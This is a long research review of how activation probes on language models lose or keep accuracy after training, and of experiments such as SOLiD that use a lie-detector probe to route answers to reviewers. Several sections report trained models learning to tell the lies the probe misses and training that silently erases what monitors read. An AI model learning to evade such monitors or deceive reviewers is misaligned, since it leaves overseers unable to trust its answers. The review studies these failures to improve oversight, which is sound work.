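1. Run the same texts through the old model and the updated one, and save both sets of activations at the layer the probe reads.
2. Fit a map A that turns each new activation into the old activation for the same text, as closely as possible.
3. For any later text, compute the updated model's activation h, apply the map, and give the unchanged probe Ah in place of h.

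In the online shop, an update moved a false reply's activations from (2, −1, 0.5) to (1.6, −1, 0.3) and its score from 1.0 to 0.56. Suppose the update had shrunk the first number by a fifth and the third by two fifths for every text. The map could then be fitted using only messages about opening hours. It would multiply the first number by 1.25 and the third by 1.67, which would return the false reply's activations to (2, −1, 0.5) and its score to 1.0. Fitting the map would require no labelled lies, and every probe at that layer could use it.

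Duan tried realignment on 216 cells. In 105 of them, the probe had not lost enough accuracy to need repair, and realignment repaired the probe in the other 111. The standard for repair was lenient. A probe passed if it regained half its lost AUC or rose above 0.70, so one that had fallen from 0.90 to 0.66 would pass at 0.71.

The AUC values are better evidence than the pass rate. Probes for personal information started with an AUC of 0.855, fell by between 0.13 and 0.15 after the update, and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861 with the best label-free method. Harmfulness probes also returned to their original level. When Duan shuffled the pairs so that the map matched each text's new activation to a different text's old one, the probes got much worse, so the repair depends on pairing activations from the same text.

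*Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports a similar result for the probes that had fallen to near chance within 1,500 training steps. An affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant shift, restored them in all nine cases. A rotation alone recovered about half the drift. Full recovery also needed changes that rotation cannot make, such as stretching, in roughly 16 to 64 dimensions. Rotation can fall short because it preserves a vector's length, whereas the false reply's vector in the shop example shrank from about 2.3 to 1.9.

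The same study found a kind of training that does erase information. One network described the model's activations in words, and a second reconstructed the activations from the description. Training the model to make its activations more like the reconstructions removed facts that probes had been able to read, and freshly fitted probes also lost accuracy. The model still predicted text as well as before, so a developer monitoring its ordinary performance would not have noticed the loss.

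A probe can fail even when the fit between old and new activations is good. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) uses unlabelled neutral text to move probes between different models, and finds that better alignment does not mean better probe transfer, possibly because the fit measures errors in every direction while a linear probe uses only one. A developer still needs some labelled examples to check the repaired probe.

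### Probes that stayed accurate

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports much less damage, even after heavier training. Tsatsos fitted probes for unsafe requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to the developer's chat version of each model and to a version that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had turned by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

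A large rotation can be harmless because a linear probe's output changes only when activations move along its weight vector w. If the classes formed two equal round clouds and nothing else changed, a 30° rotation would leave the old probe with cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation available to a new one. For the DeepSeek versions, this formula predicted 82% to 86%, but the probes kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the probes' output. The angle is therefore a poor substitute for measuring accuracy.

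The probes' thresholds worked less well on the DeepSeek versions than on the base models. The probes raised false alarms on 38% to 68% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, up from 29% to 42% on the base models. As in Shire and Kim's comparisons, the false positive rate rose while the AUC barely changed.

Two differences may help explain why Tsatsos found so much less damage than Duan. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, the dataset Duan used for the refusal probe, which was the most stable of Duan's four probes. Tsatsos also averaged activations over the last eight tokens of a plain prompt, while Duan read the single token before the answer in a chat format.

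The position where the answer forms may be especially prone to drift. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions, using a similarity index with a maximum of 1. In three model families, similarity was between 0.97 and 0.999 for the tokens of the text being judged, but between 0.44 and 0.99 at the answer position. The index tends to overstate similarity, so the difference between positions is more informative than the high values. That difference was weaker in Gemma 3, where the text tokens changed noticeably too.

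Some probes stay accurate through much longer stretches of training. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) followed the open model OLMo3-7B through pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Given a question, their probes predict whether the model will answer it correctly. The best design is a small neural network that takes activations from many layers as input. Fitted at step 200,000, it had an AUC of 0.76 and still scored 0.75 on the final checkpoint, more than a million steps later. The AUC of a second design, which adds a LoRA adapter to the model, fell from 0.67 to 0.57 over the same period.

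This result does not apply directly to safety probes. Linear probes, the kind Duan tested, did poorly from the start, with an average AUC of 0.58. A probe that predicts success may also rely partly on how hard a question is, which training doesn't change. The predicted success rate could also be wrong even when the probe could still rank questions by likely success. When Liu and colleagues added noise to the model's weights, its success rate fell from 50% to 29%. The probe predicted 46%, although its AUC was still 0.76.

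### When the model's beliefs change too

A probe's accuracy can also fall because the update changed what the model treats as true. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a fictitious AI company and its assistant. They fitted truth probes on the original models, using simple facts about subjects such as cities and translation, then applied the probes unchanged to the trained models.

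The probes remained fairly accurate on facts unrelated to the documents. With no system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation), the average AUC fell from 0.978 to 0.899 on Qwen3-14B and from 0.982 to 0.939 on Llama-3.3-70B. Separating real people, places and things from fictional or made-up ones was harder. AUC for this task fell from 0.84 to 0.65 on Qwen3-14B, but only from 0.84 to 0.82 on Llama-3.3-70B.

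The fall on Qwen may reflect a change in the model rather than an error in the probe. When asked directly, the trained model gave well-known fictional entities an average probability of 53% of being real, up from about 6%. If its internal representation had changed in the same way, the probe was reading that representation correctly. A further round of fine-tuning lowered the probability to 16% and raised the probe's AUC to 0.91. On Llama, however, the answers became much more credulous while the probe hardly changed, so a model's answers can also change without a matching change in its internal representations.

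Realignment maps the updated model's activations back to the old ones. It treats the old activations as the right target, so it could hide a real change in the model's beliefs. A fall in AUC shows only that the probe's scores match the labels less well, so the developer also has to find out whether the model's own judgement has changed.

Nutter and colleagues also found that accuracy depends on the system prompt. When they scaled up the learned changes in Qwen3-14B by half, the same probe scored 0.994 on plain statements and 0.797 when the system prompt concerned the fictitious assistant. A drift test that omits the prompts used in practice can miss most of the loss.

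### Drift during ordinary reinforcement learning

Most of these updates trained models to imitate examples or predict text. The few measurements from reinforcement learning, in runs where no probe affected the reward, show less drift.

For their Stanford course project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a half-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A program checked each answer and supplied the reward. Before training, a probe distinguished correct solutions from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.912. After 100 training steps, a newly fitted probe reached 0.982, and a probe fitted on the starting model reached 0.953.

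The old probe was less accurate than a probe could now be, but its AUC was still higher than the starting model's 0.912. A developer who compared it only with its earlier score would have seen no problem. The figures come from each model's own answers, so they reflect both changes in the text and drift in the features.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating feature drift. They followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints of GRPO training on mathematics. They compared the checkpoints using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. They trained one autoencoder on activations from all the checkpoints, so each feature kept the same definition throughout.

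The changes were small and gradual, and only about ten features changed substantially. The largest change was more than four times as big at layer 27 as at layer 6. The features that grew stronger mostly concerned layout, such as breaks between steps and the symbols around formulas. About 86% of the strengthening occurred in the first 50 steps, so it may be worth checking probes early in a run as well as at the end. Du and colleagues did not test a safety probe, and even a small change can affect a probe's output if it lies along the probe's weight vector.

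Tsatsos had hoped to include models trained only by reinforcement learning, but the available checkpoints barely differed from the base model. For the same prompt, their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the DeepSeek versions. Laubrock's evidence is consistent with this, though it concerns answers rather than probes. OLMo 2's judgements of whether a person or an AI wrote a text changed mainly during supervised fine-tuning, and hardly at all during the later preference and reinforcement learning stages.

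These results suggest that short reinforcement learning runs on checkable problems move features only slightly. They provide little evidence about long runs, or about rewards for properties such as honesty, where training might more directly change the features that a safety probe reads.

### If the probe had influenced the update

In Duan's benchmark and the other drift measurements above, the probe had no influence on the training. Realignment could be less reliable when the probe does influence training, and these results don't test that case.

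Realignment works when an update changes the activations of neutral texts and of lies in roughly the same way. This is plausible for routing and for rewards with stopped gradients, because neither puts direct pressure on the features. But realignment would not fix selection, because even a perfect map would only reproduce the score each text had under the original model, which a frozen copy also does.

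A loss on live features is riskier because it can change the activations of lies without changing those of other texts. Suppose the shop's update had affected only false replies. Messages about opening hours would have the same activations before and after the update, so a map fitted on them would change nothing, and the false reply would keep its score of 0.56. A refitted probe might still detect the reply if false replies differed from true ones in some other way.

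*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* provides some indirect evidence of how probes lose accuracy. When the probe was the training target, refitted probes rotated by up to about 90°, but harmful and harmless answers remained separable. A frozen probe's average score fell for both kinds of answer. An affine map could correct a shift that was the same for all texts, but a map fitted on neutral text would miss any part of the shift that occurred only in the model's answers. If training erased the information that the probe relied on, neither an affine map nor a refitted probe could recover it.

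A developer can look for these problems by testing both a realigned probe and a refitted one on the same newly labelled answers. If both work, the update probably moved the features in a way that can be detected with neutral text, as in Duan's benchmark. If only the refitted probe works, the update may have affected the monitored answers differently from neutral text, or the texts used to fit the map may have been too few or too narrow. If both fail, the model may have stopped representing the property, or may represent it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

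## Experiments in which a lie detector decides which answers get a careful reviewer

Cundy and Gleave used a probe in training only to choose which answers a careful reviewer would check. They call the scheme SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detector). It could make a model more honest, because reviewers catch more of its lies, or favour the lies that the probe misses. Their experiments produced both outcomes, depending mainly on how many lies the probe caught and which algorithm trained the model.

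### How SOLiD works

SOLiD assumes two kinds of reviewer. Costly reviewers recognise lies and prefer the truth. Cheap reviewers prefer a lie to the truth if they don't notice that it is a lie. The scheme has five steps:

1. Costly reviewers mark a small set of answers as truthful or deceptive.
2. The developer trains a probe to tell the two apart from the model's activations.
3. The probe scores a much larger set of answers. Those it flags go to costly reviewers, and the rest go to cheap ones.
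4. The reviewers' scores determine the preferred answer in each pair.
5. The developer trains the model on these preferences.

To test the scheme, Cundy and Gleave had large language models write DolusChat, a set of 65,000 examples. Each contains background, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer that contradicts the background. In one example, a faulty filter has caused an entertainment app to recommend unsuitable material to children. The company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it and reports a rise in app usage.

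The probe is linear and reads the middle layer at the end of the answer. Cundy and Gleave used 5% of the examples to train it and set its threshold, another 5% for the final evaluation, and the remaining 58,500 to train the model. They varied the true positive rate by moving the threshold of the same probe. It caught between about 35% and 99.8% of lies, and catching more lies meant flagging more truthful answers, up to a quarter of them.

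### From rewards to labels

No people reviewed the 58,500 pairs. A fixed rule stood in for them, giving a lie that the probe missed a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1, and a lie that the probe caught −1. The chance that an answer with reward a beats one with reward b is

exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

A missed lie therefore beats the truth with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%, and a caught lie does so with probability 0.37 / (0.37 + 2.72), or 12%. Cundy and Gleave print 5% for the second figure, but their formula gives 12%. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) also reports 12% for the same rewards. The 5% may come from mistakenly comparing a caught lie with a missed one, since their rewards differ by three points and a three-point gap gives 5%.

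If the probe catches a share t of the lies, a lie earns 2 − 3t on average, which is less than the truth earns whenever t is above one third. A model that could not tell which lies the probe would catch should therefore do better by telling the truth, even with a fairly weak probe.

The same arithmetic shows why a developer might want a probe. Cundy and Gleave consider 120,000 answers, a tenth of them lies, and a probe that catches 80% of lies with a 5% false positive rate. Collecting enough lies to train the probe takes about 3,000 costly reviews, and checking the answers it flags takes another 15,000. If the developer spent those 18,000 reviews on randomly chosen answers, they would catch only 15% of the lies. By the formula above, a lie would then earn an average reward of 1.55, more than a truthful answer. If the probe chose which answers to review, the average reward for a lie would be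 −0.4.

### Fixed pairs and fresh answers

Cundy and Gleave first fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers, which gave them a reference model. They then continued training with either DPO or GRPO.

DPO learns directly from the pairs. For a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, it computes

margin = β [log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))]

where π is the policy's probability for an answer and π₀ is the reference model's. Training increases this margin, with less pressure as it grows. If the policy has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, the margin is 0.14 when β is 0.1.

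GRPO needs a reward model, so Cundy and Gleave trained one on the same pairs to give preferred answers higher scores. The policy then writes eight answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

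With both algorithms, the probe affects training only through the preference labels, unlike in the later experiments that use its score as a reward.

### How often the trained models lied

With GRPO, the trained model lied much less once the probe's true positive rate passed a threshold. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the model lied in more than 85% of its answers when the probe caught less than about 70% of lies, and in less than 25% when it caught more than 80%. The exact threshold is uncertain, since an appendix to the original paper puts it nearer 60%.

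DPO models lied in less than 25% of answers at realistic true positive rates. The share rose gradually as the probe became weaker but never exceeded 65%. On average, DPO models lied about half as often as GRPO models.

Cundy and Gleave examined three of the trained models on 100 prompts each. The third column below applies the label probabilities from the previous calculation to each probe's true positive rate.

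| Algorithm | Lies the probe caught during labelling | Pairs in which the label favoured the lie | Trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |

In the first row, the labels favoured the truth in most pairs, but the model lied almost every time. The model must have learned to produce the kind of lie that the probe missed, because learning only that reviewers tend to prefer the truth could not have led to this result. Nearly all of its lies scored below the threshold used in labelling, though many still scored well above truthful answers. A developer could have found these by lowering the threshold, but that would also have caused more false alarms.

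The DPO model's lying was closer to the average preference in its labels. Many of its answers also had raised detector scores, but 85% of those were truthful, so a lower threshold would have flagged many honest answers.

### Why exploration matters

GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose the reward model reproduces the three rewards exactly. If all eight answers to a prompt are truthful, they score the same, and the update favours none of them. If seven are truthful and one is a lie that the probe would miss, the lie scores 2.6 standard deviations above the group's average and each truthful answer scores 0.4 below it. The update makes that lie more likely, so similar lies appear more often in later groups and are reinforced again.

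By contrast, a lie that the probe would catch falls 2.6 standard deviations below the average. Over many groups, training can therefore suppress the lies that the probe catches while increasing those it misses. This is the selection described in the theory section.

DPO trains on one truthful answer and one lie for each prompt, both written in advance. The model can learn that lies win more often when the probe is weak, but DPO doesn't sample new lies and score them during training. Cundy and Gleave think this explains the gap between the algorithms. Their comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of exploration, because GRPO also used a separate reward model and a small bonus for varied output. Running DPO on new pairs sampled from the current policy would be a more direct test.

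Exploration also needs a reward model that can distinguish missed lies from caught ones. With 58,500 lies in the training data, a probe that catches 57% of them leaves about 25,000 missed lies to learn from, while one that catches 95% leaves about 2,900. In separate runs, Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model directly on the three reward values, as a stand-in for a more capable one. It recognised about 70% of missed lies when the probe caught 60% of lies, but only 35% when the probe caught 88%.

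GRPO models trained with this better reward model remained deceptive until the probe caught about 75% of lies. The more accurate reward model therefore made the scheme less safe, because it more faithfully reproduced the cheap reviewers' preference for lies they did not notice. As the probe's true positive rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of missed lies that the reward model recognised rose from 35% to 55%, while the share of lies in the policy's answers rose from about 25% to 90%. Repeated reinforcement might also have turned a modest difference in the reward model into a large one in the policy, but the experiments did not test this.

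### The effect of the KL penalty

In these experiments, the KL penalty kept the policy close to a reference model that seldom lied. With a probe that caught about 68% of lies, raising the penalty's strength β from 0 to 0.5 reduced the share of lies from 95% to 25%. With a probe that caught about 91%, β made much less difference. DPO was also insensitive to β. In a test with a probe that caught about 90% of lies, the share of lies under DPO was below 10% at every β.

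The penalty is most useful when the probe is mediocre and the algorithm explores. It also needs an honest reference model, since staying close to a dishonest one would preserve its lies. Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of the largest models would accept a penalty this strong, because reasoning models are being trained with smaller and smaller values of β. In their own runs, very small values made the answers repetitive as well as deceptive.

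### Larger models

Hollinsworth and colleagues, including Cundy and Gleave, repeated the experiment on five Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. They used CISPO, a variant of GRPO that works better with answers generated by a slightly older version of the policy. A fixed β lets models of different sizes change by different amounts, so they instead held the KL divergence near a target of 0.15. A controller strengthened the penalty when the divergence rose above the target and relaxed it when the divergence fell below.

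The main measure is undetected deception, the share of all answers that are lies the probe does not flag. When the probe caught 99% of lies during labelling, undetected deception fell from 34% in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 14% in the 405-billion-parameter one. The largest model had only one run at each setting, but the downward trend in Llama remained significant without it when the probe caught at least 80% of lies. At lower detection rates the trend was less certain, and in Qwen it was not significant at 70% or below.

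The final evaluation used the same strict threshold for every model, a deception probability of 0.999. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, that threshold caught only about 80% of lies, so the 14% may include lies that the more sensitive setting used in labelling would have flagged.

The two papers' percentages are not directly comparable either. Both used the language model GPT-4o to judge whether answers were lies, but Hollinsworth and colleagues told it to count misleading omissions as lies. For one 8-billion-parameter model, this raised the measured share of lies from 57.5% to 74%. A person reviewed the 33 answers that GPT-4o judged differently under the two sets of instructions, and agreed with the judgment under the new instructions on 28.

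To explain the results, Hollinsworth and colleagues examined how the probe affected the reward model. They measured the chance that each reward model scored a random undetected lie above a random honest answer. This chance was lower when the probe had a higher true positive rate. Policies were more honest when the chance was lower, with a correlation that ranged from 0.52 to 0.87 across groups of Llama runs and from 0.73 to 0.94 for Qwen.

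Larger reward models were better at favouring undetected lies when the detector's true positive rate was 80% or less, which should have made larger policies more deceptive. But larger reference models lied less to begin with, and the KL limit kept the policies close to them. In 12 of 14 groups of experiments, a regression found no significant difference between the effects of the reward model and the reference model. This evidence is correlational, and model size could influence all of these quantities.

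The favourable trend could therefore depend on having an honest reference model. A developer who started from a large model that already often lied would have a capable reward model without an honest reference model to compensate.

### False alarms and missed lies

SOLiD saves money only if the probe rarely flags truthful answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes trained on DolusChat and on two other datasets. MASK puts a model under pressure to deceive, and TrueFalseFacts consists of simple true and false statements. All the probes then labelled DolusChat answers. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' summary for FAR.AI, the false positive rates at a 90% true positive rate are:

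| Data used to train the probe | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43% to 67% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | Not given |

For 58,500 truthful answers, a false positive rate of 0.3% means about 180 unnecessary careful reviews. A rate of 14% means about 8,200, and 67% means about 39,000. The trained models lied undetected about as often with the transferred probes as with the DolusChat probe, so the main harm was the additional unnecessary reviews.

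A mismatch also arose within DolusChat, because the original probe learned from answers written by other language models. When Hollinsworth and colleagues applied it to answers written by the 8-billion-parameter model itself, it flagged more than half of the truthful ones at high true positive rates. The features still came from the original model, so these false alarms came from the different text rather than from feature drift. Training the probe on the model's own answers reduced the false alarms. A policy's answers also change during training, so a probe that works on them at the start may need new examples later.

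The probe may also catch far fewer lies than its measured rate suggests. To collect lies in the model's own words, the researchers usually instructed it to deceive, but it sometimes lied without instruction. The probe flagged only 9% of the 271 uninstructed lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of the 122 from the 70-billion-parameter one. These were a small minority of all the lies, which numbered 2,979 and 2,928 respectively. Many were subtle, and some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer, so the judge's labels may be open to dispute.

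Even so, a high true positive rate on instructed lies is weak evidence that a detector will catch the lies a developer most needs to catch. Other kinds of detector have a similar problem. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies that open models had written themselves. On unfamiliar kinds of lies, the detectors barely outperformed models that were simply told to look for lies.

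### Rejecting flagged answers without a review

SOLiD-Defer, a cheaper version of the scheme, stops using the costly reviewers once the probe is trained. Every flagged answer gets a reward of −1, whether or not it is a lie. With 60,000 lies, 60,000 truthful answers, a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, this saves 48,600 costly reviews.

SOLiD-Defer saves money by removing the costly reviewer, who would have corrected the probe's mistakes. Suppose the probe flags a truthful answer and misses the lie paired with it. The lie scores 2 under both methods. Under SOLiD, the costly reviewer still gives the truthful answer a 1, so it wins 27% of the time. Under SOLiD-Defer, the truthful answer gets −1 and wins only 5% of the time. If the probe flags both answers, each is equally likely to win under SOLiD-Defer.

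Cundy and Gleave found that SOLiD-Defer produced mostly honest models when the probe caught 80% to 90% of lies. When it caught 95%, one model lied much more often. They suggested that the growing number of false alarms had given the reward model useful information about the probe.

Hollinsworth and colleagues did not reproduce this increase. With either version of the scheme, undetected deception was about 10% to 20% once the probe caught at least 90% of lies. They then used a probe trained on MASK. At a 99% true positive rate, this probe wrongly flagged roughly half of the 8-billion-parameter model's truthful training answers, but SOLiD-Defer still gave nearly the same result as SOLiD. That result appears in an appendix, and their summary is more cautious, making the match between the two versions conditional on a low false positive rate.

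One possible explanation, which the researchers proposed but did not test, is that the probe mostly flagged ambiguous truthful answers and left the clearest ones alone, so training still favoured clear honesty. They also did not measure whether training affected the model's other abilities, and rejecting half of all truthful answers could make a model less useful without making it less honest.

### What the experiments held still

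In both papers, the probe read the original model's activations throughout. It labelled the training pairs once, before the policy learned from them. Later updates changed the policy's answers and features but could not change those labels. The reward model also had its own adapter, which policy training did not update. The experiments therefore allowed text shift but prevented feature drift from affecting the supervision.

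The final evaluations also used the original model's activations, so they may have missed something in the trained policy. Hollinsworth and colleagues checked this in an appendix by training new probes on the trained policies' activations for the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models and recalculating undetected deception. With three runs per setting, the new results matched the original ones to within the variation between runs at every true positive rate.

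This is good evidence that the published rates do not depend on which model supplied the features. It also suggests that training had not removed the information a new probe needs. But the researchers did not relabel any data with the new probes or continue training on the results, so the check does not test the loop. It also does not show how an old probe would perform on the new features. Cundy and Gleave did plot the unchanged probe's scores on three trained policies' own activations, for 100 prompts each, but they did not use those scores in training either.

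### What a test with several rounds would add

Feature drift is a practical concern because the GRPO results change abruptly. If a lie detector lost 12 percentage points after an update, as Duan's high-stakes probes typically did, its true positive rate could fall from 80% to 68%. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, a difference of about that size separated mostly honest models from mostly deceptive ones. However, Duan did not test lie detectors, and the short reinforcement learning runs in the previous section moved features much less.

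A direct test would repeat the whole SOLiD procedure several times. In each round, the current policy would write new answers, the probe would route them to reviewers, and the developer would train a new reward model and continue training the policy. Three versions of the experiment could start from the same policy:

- The probe reads a frozen copy of the original model.
- The same probe reads the current policy's activations.
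- The developer refits the probe on the current policy's activations before each round.

In every version, careful reviewers would also check a random sample of unflagged answers, to avoid the problem of selective labels.

If the probe missed more lies in all three versions, changes in the answers would be the likely cause. If only an unchanged probe reading the current policy missed more, feature drift would be the likely cause, and refitting would be a remedy. If refitting didn't help but using the frozen copy did, the policy's features might have become less informative, or the refitted probe might have been trained on too few of the new lies. The test should include true positive rates between 60% and 90%, where small losses could have the largest effect.

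Neither SOLiD paper ran such a test. Cundy and Gleave mention a detector that keeps learning during labelling to reduce costs, but they do not analyse it. Related work on preferences is similar to a single round of SOLiD-Defer. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained a probe on up to 500 labelled pairs and used it to label up to 50,000 more, with no reviewer checking the results. In their main procedure, the probe labels the data before preference training begins.

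They also compared activations on PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people of many backgrounds. The average activations for preferred and rejected answers differed clearly in pretrained models, but much less or not at all in standard versions that had been through fine-tuning and preference training. Training on one set of preferences may therefore weaken the signal a probe needs to recognise another, a problem that might show up over several rounds.

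## Experiments in which the model's features choose its training data

A developer can also use a model's features to choose its training examples. SOLiD-Defer came close to this by rejecting flagged answers without a review, but it kept them in the training data as the less preferred half of a pair, whereas a filter would remove them. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes one-shot scoring, which fixes the selection before training starts, from iterative re-scoring, which updates the selection during training. Only re-scoring can create a loop in which training changes the model's features and the changed features alter the selection.

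### Finding a direction for a trait

Many such filters start from a direction in activation space that corresponds to a trait. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a well-known recipe in 2025 and called the results persona vectors. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted the recipe to follow four traits, including sycophancy, through the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. Their version has four steps:

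1. Write prompts that call for the trait and matching prompts that call for its opposite.
2. Have the model continue each prompt. A second model scores the continuations, and the researchers keep only those that are coherent and express what the prompt asked for.
3. Average the activations at one layer over the tokens of each continuation, then over each group.
4. Subtract the second group's average from the first's. The result is the trait direction v.

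The projection of a text's activation h onto the direction v is h·v divided by the length of v. This projection is a linear probe whose weights come from subtraction instead of fitting. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used their directions to steer the model, by adding v to its activations while it wrote, and not to filter data.

### Removing examples that make a model more compliant

*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) filtered training data with a similar direction. The researchers studied a known side effect of fine-tuning, in which a model trained on harmless instructions starts answering harmful requests it used to refuse. They found that the activations of a fine-tuned Llama 3 model still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but had moved towards compliance. They therefore computed a compliance direction from 100 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmful answer and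 a refusal.

Each training example then gets the score

score = (h_train − h_own)·v

where h_train is the average activation over the answer in the training data, h_own is the same average for the answer the model would have written itself, and v has length 1. A high score means that the training answer is more compliant than the model's own. Generating an answer to every prompt would be expensive, so Zhang and colleagues replace h_own with the activation at the prompt's last token. They read the layer where harmful answers and refusals lie furthest apart along v, compared with the spread within each group. This was layer 14 in both Llama models and layer 19 in Qwen2.5.

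The best evidence that the score predicts the effect of training comes from fine-tuning on the highest- and lowest-scoring examples. Before any fine-tuning, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 13% of the requests in the DirectHarm4 benchmark. This rose to 64% after training on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples from Alpaca, a common instruction dataset, and to 37% after training on random examples. It fell to 1.5% after training on the lowest-scoring ones. Zhang and colleagues also report a correlation above 0.9 between the average score of a set of answers and how compliant GPT-4 judged those answers to be. That correlation shows that the score measures compliance in a text, which is a weaker result than showing that it predicts how a model will behave after training on the text.

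They then removed the highest-scoring 20% of 10,000 examples and trained on the rest:

| Model and dataset | Harmful answers before fine-tuning | After training on all the data | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 14.25% |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 11% | 61.75% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 11% | 80.5% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.75% | 26.75% |

The table leaves out Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 on Dolly, another instruction dataset, because their published results contain identical sets of figures that should be unrelated, probably because of a copying error. In the four remaining cases, filtering prevented 48% to 86% of the rise in harmful answers. The reduction in data does not explain this, since removing 20% of the data with GradSafe, a weaker method, lowered the Llama 3.1 figure on Alpaca only to 58.25%.

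An earlier filter, *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), doesn't need an answer from the model. It scores each example by how much closer its activation is to the activations of harmful answers than to those of refusals. Scoring Alpaca took half an hour. The benefit was smaller on specialised data. For Llama 3, harmful answers fell from 28% with random selection to 22% with the filter on coding data, but only from 18.75% to 18% on mathematics.

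Both filters score the data once, using the model that the developer is about to train, but the scoring can also be done with other models. A different paper with the same short title, *DataShield* (2026), filtered the Dolly dataset using the features of a few source models and reused the result to train models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. These models showed less harmful behaviour than with random filtering.

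Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, also scored data with a separate model, but used gradients. An example's gradient describes how training on it would change the weights. At each layer it combines the activations going in with the error signals coming back, so it depends on how the model represents the text. Reddy and colleagues used a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model to compute gradients for the 939,343 examples in the Tulu 3 dataset, then removed the 20% whose gradients best matched those of unsafe answers. Scoring took about an hour on eight H100 processors. On a standard jailbreak test, harmful answers then fell from 47.7% to 37% in a larger Qwen model, from 38% to 30% in Llama and from 48% to 41% in Olmo. Removing the 20% that a language model rated least safe instead made almost no difference to Qwen or Llama.

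### A second round of filtering

Suppose the maker of a homework tutor uses Zhang and colleagues' formula to filter flattery out of the training data, removing any response that scores above 1.0 (all numbers here are invented). At the end of a typical prompt, the starting tutor's activation has a projection of 0.6 on the flattery direction. "You're a genius!" has a projection of 2.0, so it scores 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4 and the filter removes it. "Good start, now check line two" has a projection of 1.4, so it scores 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8 and stays.

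Training on the remaining replies makes the tutor plainer, and its activation at the end of the same prompt now has a projection of 0.3. In the second round, "Good start, now check line two" still has a projection of 1.4, but it now scores 1.1, so the filter removes it. If the developer had kept the first round's flattery, the tutor's own projection might have risen to 0.9, and the reply would have scored 0.5. The first round of filtering therefore affects which replies the filter removes in the second. A third round could leave the tutor with no encouragement to learn from. Scoring every batch with a saved copy of the starting tutor would prevent this, because the reply would always score 0.8.

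Zhang and colleagues found that after ordinary fine-tuning, the model's activations at the end of harmful prompts had moved along the compliance direction, so h_own does change with training. However, they scored each dataset only once, so the effect of one round's removals on the next is an inference from their formula.

If h_own moved by the same amount along v for every prompt, the ranking would stay the same, and removing a fixed share, as Reddy and colleagues did, would avoid the tutor's problem. But two rounds at 20% on the same dataset remove 36% of it, whether or not any harmful examples are left. When Reddy and colleagues removed 40% in one pass, Llama's rate of harmful answers was 39%, slightly above the 38% for unfiltered data. This result is from only one model, but it suggests that repeated filtering could lose its benefit.

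A developer who re-scores the data must also decide whether to recompute the direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that a direction from the earliest usable checkpoint had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the one from the end of pretraining, but directions from very early checkpoints still steered the finished model towards the trait. Filtering is more demanding, because a direction can steer a model without ranking the right examples at the top. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which used persona vectors to audit open models, leaves open whether its map of traits still holds after fine-tuning.

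### Comparing old scores with recomputed ones

Research on choosing useful training data has studied re-scoring more directly. Much of it builds on LESS, a 2024 method that gives higher scores to examples whose gradients match those of a target task. According to *ClusterUCB* (2025), LESS combines scores from several checkpoints of a trial run and selects data once, while later work recomputes the scores after each training period because the old ones become less informative.

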